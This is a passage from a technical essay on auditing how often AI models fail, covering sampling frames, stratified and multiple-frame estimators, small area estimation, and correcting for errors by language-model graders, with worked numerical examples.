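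Five of 41 models attempted each example, and experienced workers graded the results. Across all the models, including older ones, 60% of responses were good enough to use without edits. The figure was 49.8% for legal work and 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair.

The 31% failure rate covers only the parts of repair work that involve a useful amount of text, because the GPT-4 screen removed purely physical tasks. The average also isn't weighted by how often workers do each task, so one they do once a year can count as much as one they do every hour.

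*GDPval* (2025), a test from OpenAI, has experts write the tasks. It covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, but an outside auditor can draw only from the 220 public tasks. *GDPval* leaves out manual work and tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Each prompt also supplies the full context, although *GDPval* acknowledges that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. A model that does well on these tasks could still fail often when users leave out details.

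*ORQA* (2026), a framework for generating questions about professional knowledge, notes that paying experts to write tasks becomes expensive across hundreds of occupations, especially if the work has to be repeated. It also cites research that found benchmarks for AI agents to be heavily biased towards computing and mathematical jobs.

An auditor could take the tasks from O\*NET and the weights from studies of how people use AI. Mertens and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, by Appel and colleagues and by Tomlinson and colleagues, that match AI conversations to O\*NET tasks. With the failure rates above, a service whose requests were 80% legal and 20% repair work would fail about 46% of the time, and one with the opposite mix would fail about 35% of the time. But the weights would describe only the services in those studies, and O\*NET has no natural category for a teenager's homework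 or a conversation about a divorce.

### Grids and templates

A designer can also make up a population of cases by combining categories. Ten topics, five types of user and four situations give 200 combinations, and a language model can write ten cases for each in a few minutes. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) built a smaller grid this way, with six deceptive behaviours, four situations and five scenarios for each combination.

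Grids are good for comparing situations because even rare combinations get enough cases. The average failure rate over a grid is much harder to interpret. If a model fails on 30% of cases in one of 24 equally sized cells and on 1% in each of the others, the grid average is 2.2%. The failure rate in real use would be about 1.0% if the high-failure cell made up 0.1% of use, and 6.8% if it made up 20%.

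An auditor who knows how common each combination is can reweight the cells. Within a cell, however, the messages the model wrote may be tidier than real ones, with fewer typos, half-finished thoughts and pasted emails. The auditor can't correct for this with weights, because nobody knows the chance that the model would have written any particular message.

A template is narrow enough that the auditor can list every prompt it produces and draw from the list with known probabilities. For example, the question "How much of this medicine can I give a child of this age and weight?" has 72,000 versions if it covers 200 medicines, 12 ages and 30 weights. If the auditor tests 3,000 of these at random and finds no failures, the failure rate across all 72,000 is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

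But that bound covers only this wording, and a parent might instead write, "He's six, he had two spoonfuls at lunch and he's still hot." Filling each gap in a template independently also produces implausible combinations, such as a one-year-old who weighs 50 kg. If an auditor draws 100 prompts from each of 30 templates, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect reduces the effective sample size from 3,000 to about 144.

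### Existing benchmarks

Most benchmark makers do not draw their questions at random from a defined set of tasks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used some random sampling, but only 7.0% used it exclusively.

The review is less clear about convenience sampling. Its results section gives two shares, 12.3% and "another 27.0%", which add up to 39.3%, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the share that used the method at all.

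The higher figure, 39.3%, fits the other shares better. Single-method benchmarks make up 47.6% of the total. If the remaining 52.4% each used at least two methods, the shares for the four methods must add up to at least 152.4%. They add up to 157.8% with the higher figure and 145.5% with the lower one. The lower figure could still be right if the reviewers could not classify some benchmarks. All these shares are somewhat rough because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well.

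Bean and colleagues also found that benchmark makers wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused earlier benchmarks for 42.6% and generated questions with language models for 31.2%. Many used more than one source. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Reused test material still reflects the purpose it was written for. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Choosing hard tasks can also bias the estimated failure rate upwards. Zhao argues that many benchmarks are closer to tests for finding faults than to tests of reliability, because their makers pick hard tasks to expose weaknesses.

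Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to make benchmark results carry over to new tasks. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each one demands. Many benchmarks lacked a good range of difficulty in the ability they were meant to measure, or also demanded other abilities. The ratings predicted success on individual questions from unfamiliar benchmarks better than the other methods the researchers tried.

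An auditor could rate real requests on the same scales and use the ratings to predict the model's failure rate. This would still require a representative sample of real requests. The auditor might not have to run the model on each request and grade the output, but the estimate would then depend on accurately predicting rare failures, which are the hardest to predict.

### Complaints and incident reports

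Complaints are easy to collect, and most of them point to something that went wrong. *Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (2026) uses records of customer-support cases, such as their priority, fault category and response times, to describe how language models behave as cloud services. A platform team can use these records to see which models create the most support work, without reading customers' messages.

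The team cannot learn from customer reports how often a model fails, because it has a record of a failure only if a customer notices and reports it. Suppose two models each handle a million requests. The first fails on 2% of them, mostly by giving plausible wrong answers, and users report 1% of the failures. The second fails on 1%, mostly by crashing, and users report 5% of the failures. The first model gets 200 complaints and the second gets 500, although the first fails twice as often.

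Mixing in ordinary conversations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the PRISM experiment, which gave rejected responses a double chance of selection, participants had rated the responses they chose 81.7 out of 100 on average and the others 54.1. If participants chose two in five responses, the true average rating would be about 65.1 and the average in such a sample about 61.4. The expected gap of 3.7 points would be the same in a sample ten times as large.

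Kawano and colleagues explain that combining human grades with an AI model's scores for every response still leaves a bias if the analysis ignores how responses were selected. Their AI judge scored the responses people preferred only about 5 points higher than the others, while the participants' own ratings differed by about 28 points.

#### Why a larger sample does not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

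error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between a case's outcome and whether the case is in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was collected.

Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically about 1/√N for a population of N cases. When users or filters decide which cases get reviewed, nothing keeps ρ small. The PRISM experiment's ρ was only about 0.03, but with 5% of the responses in the sample, the square-root term is 4.4, so the error was about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the same process collects 20% of the responses, the square-root term falls to 2 but ρ roughly doubles, so the error stays the same.

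Meng applied the formula to polling before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to say how they planned to vote. He estimated ρ at about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

Rare failures make the problem worse. If a model fails in 2% of a million logged conversations, and user complaints make staff twice as likely to review a failed conversation as a successful one, a review of 50,000 conversations would find a failure rate of about 3.9%. That is nearly double the true rate, although ρ is only about 0.03. A random sample of just 53 conversations would have about the same typical error.

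An auditor can correct for selection that depends on information in the log. If the log marks every conversation that a user flagged, the auditor can draw separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged conversations, then weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of the log.

### Combining two frames

Since every substitute frame leaves something out, an auditor may want to sample from more than one. Survey statisticians do this when no single list covers a population at a reasonable cost. *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* (Lohr, 2021) describes a 1997 survey of poverty among American families. Telephone interviews were cheap, but about a fifth of poor families had no phone. The survey added a sample of addresses, where interviewers asked whether the household had a phone and gave the full interview only if it did not. Households without phones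 made up 1,488 of the 44,461 interviewed, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

That survey avoided double counting by screening out phone owners from the address sample. When screening is too costly, some cases have two chances of selection and would count too heavily. H. O. Hartley worked out how to combine the samples in 1962. For frames A and B, his estimate of the total number of failures is

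Ŷ = Ŷ(A only) + Ŷ(B only) + θ · Ŷ(both, from A) + (1 − θ) · Ŷ(both, from B)

Each Ŷ is a weighted count of failures from one sample. Each sample gives its own estimate for the cases that appear in both frames, and θ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each estimate gets. Hartley chose the θ that minimises the variance. Simpler options are to set θ to one half, or to A's share of the combined sample size after adjusting for design effects.

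Suppose a developer runs an assistant through its own app and through a partner's website. The app's log holds 800,000 requests and the partner's log holds 400,000, but 200,000 requests appear in both because the website passes some users to the app, so there are a million different requests in total. The auditor draws 2,000 requests from the app's log and 1,000 from the partner's, so each sampled request represents 400 requests in its log.

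| Where the request appears | Failures in the app sample | Failures in the partner sample | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| App only | 30 of 1,500 | | 12,000 |
| Partner only | | 25 of 500 | 10,000 |
| Both | 20 of 500 | 24 of 500 | 8,800 |
| **Total** | | | **30,800** |

With θ at one half, each sampled request from the overlap counts as 200 instead of 400, and the estimated failure rate is 3.08%. An auditor who ignored the overlap would count 39,600 failures among the million requests, a rate of 3.96%.

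Lohr also covers the case in which one source is a complete record of part of the population, which lets auditors include complaints in the estimate. Suppose staff check all 500 complaints about a million conversations and confirm 450 failures. The auditor also draws a separate random sample of 2,000 conversations from the log, none of which led to a complaint, and finds 40 failures. Each sampled conversation represents about 500, so the 40 failures represent about 20,000. The 450 confirmed failures are counted only once each, which brings the estimate to about 20,450 failures, or about 2.0% of conversations. Almost all of these estimated failures were unreported.

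#### Recognising the same case in two frames

These estimates are unbiased only if the auditor can tell which sampled cases belong to both frames. If the auditor in the example fails to recognize half of the overlap failures in each sample as belonging to both frames and counts them at full weight, the estimated rate rises from 3.08% to 3.52%.

Such mistakes happen even in surveys of people. *A method to correct for frame membership error in dual frame estimators* describes US surveys of recreational fishing that combined a list of home addresses with a register of fishing licences. When interviewers asked people whether they had a licence, some wrongly said yes and others wrongly said no. In a postal version, researchers could match addresses easily, but the questionnaire didn't ask for names, so it took a lot of effort to work out whether the respondent was the licence holder.

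Requests to a language model are harder to match across logs, because the text alone doesn't identify a request. Two logs from the same company may share an identification number for each request, which makes matching easy. Without one, matching depends on the text, but thousands of people can send the same words, and one person's request can look different in two logs if one company removed names or added instructions before storing it.

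Auditors who combine a log with a benchmark, grid or template must also decide when a case counts as being in both. The worried parent's message and the medicine template contain much the same request, but an exact text comparison would not match them. A looser comparison might, but it might also match them with a question about a dog's medicine. Moving the threshold for a match changes the size of the overlap and therefore the estimate.

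Some of the methods Lohr reviews set the weights without a variance calculation, but they use each case's chance of selection from both frames. When a language model writes the cases in one frame, those chances are no easier to calculate than the variance, because nobody can list the messages the model might have written or work out how likely it was to write the parent's message.

A more workable approach is to define the overlap by categories that a reader can check and assign each category to only one frame, as the family survey did with phones. For example, the auditor might use the log for everything the assistant already does and a grid for a feature that launches next month, so that no request has two chances of selection. But the auditor then has to assume what share of future requests will involve the new feature, and the combined failure rate depends directly on that assumption.

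## Dividing tasks into strata and allocating the sample

Models handle most everyday requests well, so an auditor who samples a log at random mostly grades successes. If failures come mostly from one kind of request, such as long agent runs, the auditor can split the log into groups called strata and draw a separate random sample from each. This can make the estimate much more precise, depending on how the auditor divides the sample among the strata.

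### The stratified and Horvitz-Thompson estimators

Let Wₕ be the share of the frame in stratum h, and p̂ₕ the failure rate among the cases sampled from it. The stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ · p̂ₕ

Suppose 10% of requests are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and the sample shows failure rates of 5% and 1%. The estimate is 1.4%, even if half the sample was in Spanish. With Nₕ cases in each stratum and nₕ of them in the sample, its variance is

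Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² · (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) · Sₕ²/nₕ

Here Sₕ² is the variance of outcomes within the stratum, which is close to pₕ(1 − pₕ), where pₕ is the stratum's failure rate. The term in brackets matters only when the auditor grades a large part of a stratum, so most of the calculations below leave it out.

Every case in stratum h has the same inclusion probability, nₕ/Nₕ. The stratified estimator is therefore a special case of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each sampled case by one divided by its inclusion probability.

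Inclusion probabilities can also differ unintentionally. For example, an auditor might pick random messages from a log and grade the whole conversation each one belongs to. A conversation with 50 messages is then about 25 times as likely to enter the sample as one with two. If half of all conversations have two messages and fail 1% of the time, and the other half have 50 messages and fail 10% of the time, the true failure rate is 5.5%, but the unweighted average would be about 9.7%. Weighting each conversation by one divided by its number of messages corrects this.

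The estimator becomes erratic if some failures have very small inclusion probabilities. When the auditor selects each case independently, its variance is

(1/N²) · Σ (1/πᵢ − 1)

where the sum runs over all the failures in the frame. An auditor will nearly always miss a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, but if it does enter the sample, it counts as 10,000 failures.

### Rules for allocating the sample

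Under proportional allocation, the auditor draws the same fraction of every stratum. Equal allocation means drawing the same number of cases from each, which suits an auditor who mainly wants to compare strata. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance of the overall rate for a fixed sample size n:

nₕ = n · WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

When failures are rare, Sₕ is roughly the square root of the failure rate. A stratum where the model fails 100 times as often should therefore have about ten times the sampling fraction.

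If the cost of grading a case differs between strata, the best nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ/√cₕ, where cₕ is the cost per case in stratum h. The last dollar spent in each stratum should reduce the variance by the same amount, since otherwise the auditor could reduce it further by moving money between strata. A dollar buys 1/cₕ cases, and each extra case reduces the variance by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². Setting the product of these equal across strata gives the rule. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive a similar square-root rule for splitting a budget between human grades and an AI grader's decisions in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

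Proportional allocation requires only the sizes of the strata, while Neyman allocation also requires their failure rates, which the auditor is trying to estimate. Choi and colleagues point out that proportional allocation also minimises the error bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of outcomes. That bound is far too loose for rare failures, since an auditor would need about 184 million cases to guarantee an error below 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence. Opoku and Banahene (2026) report an interval of this kind beside an ordinary one in *CleanScore*, an audit of whether models do better on the published wording of benchmark questions. They acknowledge that this kind of interval can be too wide to be useful.

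### A two-stratum example

Suppose stratum A contains 99% of requests and the model fails on 0.01% of them. Stratum B contains the other 1%, perhaps requests to delete files, and the model fails on 2% of those. The overall failure rate is about 0.030%, and two-thirds of the failures are in B. With 30,000 cases to grade, the rules compare as follows.

| Allocation | Cases from A | Cases from B | Expected failures | Standard error, percentage points | Variance, relative to simple random sampling |
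|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 29,700 | about 300 | 9 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| Proportional | 29,700 | 300 | 9 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Equal | 15,000 | 15,000 | about 300 | 0.0082 | 0.67 |
| Neyman | 26,283 | 3,717 | 77 | 0.0065 | 0.43 |

Proportional allocation reduces the variance by only about 1%. It fixes the number of cases from B at 300, but the auditor still has to estimate B's failure rate from about six failures. Neyman allocation gives B about 12% of the sample and divides the variance by 2.3. An auditor using simple random sampling would need about 70,000 cases to get the same variance.

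If a case from B took four times as long to grade, the cost-adjusted rule would reduce B's share of the sample to 6.6%.

The gain is limited because about 88% of the variance remaining under Neyman allocation comes from A. Even an auditor who knew B's failure rate exactly and drew the whole sample from A would reduce the variance only about threefold. To reduce it further, the auditor would have to find a way to split A into smaller strata.

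### Wrong guesses and strata with no failures

The allocation doesn't need very accurate guesses. If the auditor guesses that the model fails on 0.2% of cases in B, a tenth of the true rate, B gets 4.3% of the sample and the variance is still half that of simple random sampling. A guess of 20%, ten times the true rate, gives B 29% of the sample and works about as well. In this example, any share for B between about 1% and 67% gives a lower variance than simple random sampling. A bad guess doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights come from the sizes of the strata.

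A guess of zero is the exception, because the Neyman formula then allocates no further cases to the stratum. An auditor could make this guess for B if a pilot sample contained no failures, which has a 36% chance of happening with 50 cases. The main sample would then exclude the two-thirds of failures that are in B, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure and half a success to each pilot's results. They use ten pilot cases per stratum, which is reasonable for a model that gets a fifth of questions wrong. In the two-stratum example, though, there is about an 82% chance that ten-case pilots would contain no failures in either stratum. The adjusted failure rate would then be 4.5% in both, and the auditor would allocate the sample roughly proportionally. With pilots of 1,000 cases each, the auditor would typically find about 20 failures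 in B and none in A. The adjusted rates would give B about 6% of the sample and reduce the variance about 2.2-fold.

Pooling the pilot with the main sample can cause a small bias. The auditor draws more new cases from a stratum when its pilot contains many failures, so new cases dilute a high pilot rate more than a low one. Pooled estimates of low failure rates therefore tend to be too low. Choi and colleagues let the pilot cases represent only themselves and use the second sample to estimate the rest of the stratum. This is unbiased, but in a large log the pilot then adds almost nothing to the estimate.

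Strata with no observed failures also cause problems after the main sample is drawn. Suppose the auditor can review only 3,000 cases and uses Neyman allocation, so that 2,628 come from A. There is a 77% chance that none of these is a failure. If none is, and the 372 cases from B include seven failures, the estimate is 0.019%. The normal approximation then gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.030%, because it treats A's failure rate as known to be zero. An auditor who instead calculates an exact 97.5% upper bound for each stratum and adds them, weighted by size, gets about 0.18%, most of it from A.

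If the test finds no failures in any stratum, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is about three times the largest value of Wₕ/nₕ. With 3,000 cases, the bound is 0.100% under proportional allocation, 0.113% under the Neyman allocation above and 0.198% under equal allocation. An auditor who expects no failures and wants the lowest bound should therefore allocate proportionally. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe a related result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos for bounding the total cost of failures. If the test finds no failures, the best allocation is proportional to each stratum's share of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there, much as in sampling by severity.

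### Forming strata from free text

An auditor needs a rule that puts every case in the frame into exactly one stratum. The log may already record the language, the length of the conversation and whether the model used tools. The auditor can have a cheap language model label every message by topic. Alternatively, the auditor can convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group nearby messages into clusters.

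These labels don't have to be accurate. If a classifier puts some questions about dogs into a stratum meant for human medicine, the stratum is "messages the classifier labelled as human medicine", and the auditor can count them exactly. Poor labels make the strata more alike, which reduces the gain in precision but causes no bias.

The stratum sizes have to be accurate. If the auditor in the two-stratum example thinks B makes up 2% of requests instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate will be about 0.050% instead of 0.030%, however many cases the auditor grades. An error this large could easily occur if the auditor estimated the sizes by labelling only a few hundred messages. The auditor should also set the rule for dividing tasks into strata before looking at the grades, because boundaries drawn around known failures make the strata look more uniform than they are.

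#### Using the model's stated confidence

Choi and colleagues asked models to answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and to state the probability that each answer was correct. They sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits at each sample size. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 graded answers, estimates of it were typically off by 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation with the true variances.

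The standard formula gives an error of about 2.76 points for a simple random sample of 200. Stratifying by confidence with proportional allocation therefore reduced the error about as much as grading 50 more answers would have. Equal allocation gave a much larger error than not stratifying, because it used up grades on bands with few answers when most answers were in a few other bands.

Stated confidence can be useful for stratifying even if it is poorly calibrated, because the auditor only needs failure rates to differ between confidence bands. On a second test, with images, all eight models were overconfident, one by an average of 59.6 points. But if a model states high confidence when it fails, those failures fall in the largest band, where they are hardest to find.

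#### Clusters built from other models' failures

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped benchmark questions mainly by which of 18 models failed them and, to a small extent, by embeddings of their text. For each model in turn, Saban built clusters from the other 17 and tested how well a small sample could rank the held-out model's weaknesses. With 50 questions spread over the clusters, the estimated ranking correlated with the true one at 0.81 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order), compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for questions stratified by benchmark. With 100 questions, stratifying by benchmark did about as well as the clusters.

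This is good evidence that such clusters help diagnose weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they would help estimate a failure rate. Saban kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed, so their average failure rate would not describe ordinary use. New messages in a log also have no record of which other models fail on them, so an auditor would have to rely on embeddings. When Saban clustered by text alone, 45% of the questions fitted no cluster. Questions that fit no cluster would need their own stratum, because every case in the frame must have a chance of selection.

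### Estimates for many small groups

Auditors often want a failure rate for each language, topic or customer as well as an overall figure. A sample of several thousand may leave only 20 or 30 cases per group, which is too few for a useful estimate. Government statisticians have the same problem with small towns, and their methods for borrowing information from other places are called small area estimation.

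The standard method is a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places. It combines each group's direct estimate, which uses only that group's cases, with a prediction from a regression across all the groups:

estimate = γ · direct estimate + (1 − γ) · prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the direct estimate, and σ² measures how much the groups' true rates typically differ from the predictions. Suppose the model fails on five of 50 Welsh requests (10%), the regression predicts 4%, and true rates typically differ from predictions by 2 percentage points. Then γ is about 0.18 and the combined estimate is 5.1%. If the same 10% failure rate came from 5,000 requests, γ would be 0.96 and the combined estimate would be 9.7%.

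Kawano and colleagues tested extensions of this model on two datasets in which they knew every outcome. The first had 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, answered by Microsoft's phi-4. They sampled 10% of the questions, or about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times. Direct estimates of accuracy had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points.

Pooling the groups without any other information barely helped. The gains came from measuring each question's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly. Kawano and colleagues used this measure to correct for samples that happened to be unusually easy or hard, and to predict the accuracy for each question type. They also pooled information more strongly among question types from the same benchmark. Together these steps reduced the error to 5.9 points, and the 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of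 the time.

It was hard to tell in advance which information would help. The answers of two earlier models, a mathematics model and a small general model, correlated about equally with phi-4's results. Using the mathematics model's answers to predict accuracy by type in the Fay-Herriot model reduced the error to 7.8 points, while using the general model's answers reduced it to 7.2.

The second dataset was PRISM, with 68,371 user ratings split into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per group. The best version, which used an AI judge's scores and conversation features, reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval narrowed from 15 points to 7.

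An auditor who does not know the true rates has to use the sample to choose between such models. The usual method, cross-validation, compares each model's estimates with data held back from it. In the PRISM experiment, ordinary cross-validation overstated the chosen model's error fourfold because the held-back averages were noisy. Kawano and colleagues' corrected version came within about 7% of the true error.

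The method is much less suited to rare failures than to these two datasets, where outcomes varied a lot within each group. If a group's sample contains no failures, the usual estimate of d is zero. Then γ is 1, and the model treats the 0% failure rate as exact and ignores the other groups, when it should be using their data. With a failure rate of 0.03% and 108 cases per group, about 97% of groups would have this problem. The auditor could instead estimate d from all the groups together, or use a model designed for counts.

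Borrowing information can also hide groups with high failure rates, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. If the true failure rate for Welsh requests is 10%, the combined estimate of 5.1% is about half of it. The direct estimate and its interval are therefore worth reporting beside the combined one.

### Does dividing up the inputs beat random testing?

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether to divide a program's inputs into groups and test each group, which they call partition testing, or to test inputs at random. A 1978 book by Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for final testing, but Glenford Myers wrote in 1979 that it was probably the poorest method.

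Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and found that random testing could often be more cost-effective. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reran one of these simulations with many variations. The simulation had 25 groups of inputs, with one test for each group. Nearly every input failed in a few groups, and few inputs failed in the rest. Although this should have favoured partition testing, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 partition tests. Making the groups more uniform hardly changed the result. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitioning helps only when it leads testers to sample more heavily where failures occur.

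Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng explained the result mathematically in 1991. According to Chen and colleagues, Weyuker and Jeng showed that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on how failures are spread across the groups and how many tests each group gets. Chen and Yu later proved that proportional allocation is the only rule that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are.

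The two-stratum example shows why. With 300 tests, random testing and proportional allocation each have about an 8.6% chance of finding at least one failure. Equal allocation has a 95% chance, because it puts 150 tests in B. But if B had no failures and A had a failure rate of 0.03%, equal allocation would have a 4.4% chance, about half that of random testing.

Nair, James and colleagues (1998) argued in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* that some published conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001) found in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles* that clustering program runs by their behaviour and sampling from the clusters found failures more effectively than simple random sampling. Dividing up the inputs takes time that testers could spend on more tests. Böhme and Paul (2014)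 studied in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* how much time this can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

Most of this argument is about finding failures. As Ntafos (2001) notes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, the early studies judged each method by its chance of finding at least one failure. By that standard, the best plan in the two-stratum example is to put all 300 tests in B, which finds at least one 99.8% of the time. An auditor who did this would learn nothing about A, which contains a third of the failures, so they could not estimate the overall rate.

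The dispute did show that dividing the inputs into groups adds little to the evidence from a test with no failures. If a program passes one test in each of 100 equally common groups, the 99% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 4.5%, no matter how the groups were chosen. Hamlet and Taylor also warn against relying on tests that were chosen to expose faults. Once developers have fixed those faults, the program will pass the same tests, but this is little evidence of how often it fails on other inputs.

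## How grading errors distort a low failure rate

All the estimates so far assume that the grader can tell a failure from a success. In large samples the grader is usually another language model, like the ones OpenAI used on its difficult conversations, because people are slow and expensive. These models make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a small error rate can exceed the failure rate the auditor wants to measure.

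### More false alarms than failures

Suppose a model fails on 10 of every 100,000 replies, and an automated grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good replies. Per 100,000 replies, the grader flags about 109, of which 9 are failures and about 100 are good. Only about 8% of the flagged replies are failures, and an auditor who reported the share of flagged replies as the failure rate would give a figure about 11 times the true rate.

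In symbols, let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures the grader catches and a its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of good replies it wrongly flags. The share of all replies it flags is

q = s · p + a · (1 − p)

Missed failures hardly matter here. A grader that caught every failure would raise 110 flags instead of 109, while one with half the false-alarm rate would raise 59. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason Pinterest tunes its grader mainly to reduce false alarms. Missed failures matter more when failures are common. The grader in the example overstates failure rates below about 1% and understates higher ones.

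The number of flags is also a poor measure of changes in the model's failure rate. If the developer halved that rate, the count would fall only from 109 to about 105. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, perhaps after an update to the grader, would add 20 flags and hide the improvement.

Detailed grading rules can make this worse. Fogliato and colleagues point out that if an output must meet every criterion to pass, false alarms add up across the criteria. With ten criteria and an independent 0.1% false-alarm rate on each, the grader would wrongly fail about 1% of good outputs.

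### Correcting for the grader's error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases. The usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation above for p:

p = (q − a)/(s − a)

In the example, (0.10899% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) gives the true rate of 0.01%. But the auditor has to know s and a, and normally estimates them from outputs that people have also graded. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 replies that people have confirmed are good. The estimate of a is then exactly right, but the number flagged could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance. With 7, the corrected failure rate would be 0.043%, and with 13 it would be −0.023%.

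The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)²

where n is the number of outputs the automated grader scored, m₁ the number of confirmed failures used to estimate s, and m₀ the number of confirmed successes used to estimate a. Running the grader on more outputs shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, the last term soon dominates. To get a standard error of 3 per 100,000 in the example, the auditor would need about 1.4 million confirmed good replies. People could reach the same precision by grading about 111,000 random replies and ignoring the automated grader altogether.

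A medical example shows how much a corrected rate can depend on one test error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of rapid HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The false-positive rate came from a separate study of 32 HIV-negative women, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and about −1% with two.

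Impossible results are common with language-model graders too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100%. The correction also doesn't help when a grader flags nothing, because q is then zero and the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the other numbers are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated grader found no defects but people confirmed 23.

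Even for common failures, correcting for a grader's errors often takes more human work than it saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Calibrating the grader would have taken fewer human labels than grading a random sample directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct grading. These figures also assume that auditors can find correct and incorrect answers for calibration without extra work, which is optimistic when failures are rare.

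A grader calibrated on one model's outputs may need recalibrating for another's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction remains valid when the mix of outputs changes, if the grader's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption can fail badly. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the gap s − a was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, reusing a single calibration led to the confident conclusion that the more accurate model was worse.

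Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, stabilise the estimates by keeping s and a within ranges suggested by the human labels, and accept some bias in return. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also stratified. The gain is useful but small compared with the twelvefold difference in human labels in the rare-failure example.

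### Checking both flagged and unflagged cases

People's time is better spent checking the grader's verdicts on the log itself. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces one version to Tenenbein, who in 1970 combined a cheap, fallible classifier with an exact one used on a subsample.

1. The automated grader scores every reply in the log, or in a large random sample of it.
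2. The auditor separates the flagged replies from the unflagged ones.
3. People check a random sample from each group, including a much larger fraction of the flagged replies.
4. The auditor gives each confirmed failure its Horvitz-Thompson weight and adds up the weights.

In a log of a million replies, the grader from the example would flag about 1,090, of which 90 are real failures, and miss 10 failures among the other 998,910. Suppose people check all the flagged replies and a random sample of 5,000 others. About 95% of such samples include none of the missed failures, and the estimate is 9 per 100,000. Most of the other samples include one, which counts as about 200 failures and raises the estimate to 29 per 100,000. Over many samples, the estimates average 10 per 100,000, the true rate.

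Finding no missed failures in a sample is only weak evidence that the grader misses few. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 5,000 unflagged replies puts an upper bound of about 0.06% on the failure rate among such replies. The upper bound on the overall rate is therefore about 69 per 100,000, almost all of it from unflagged replies.

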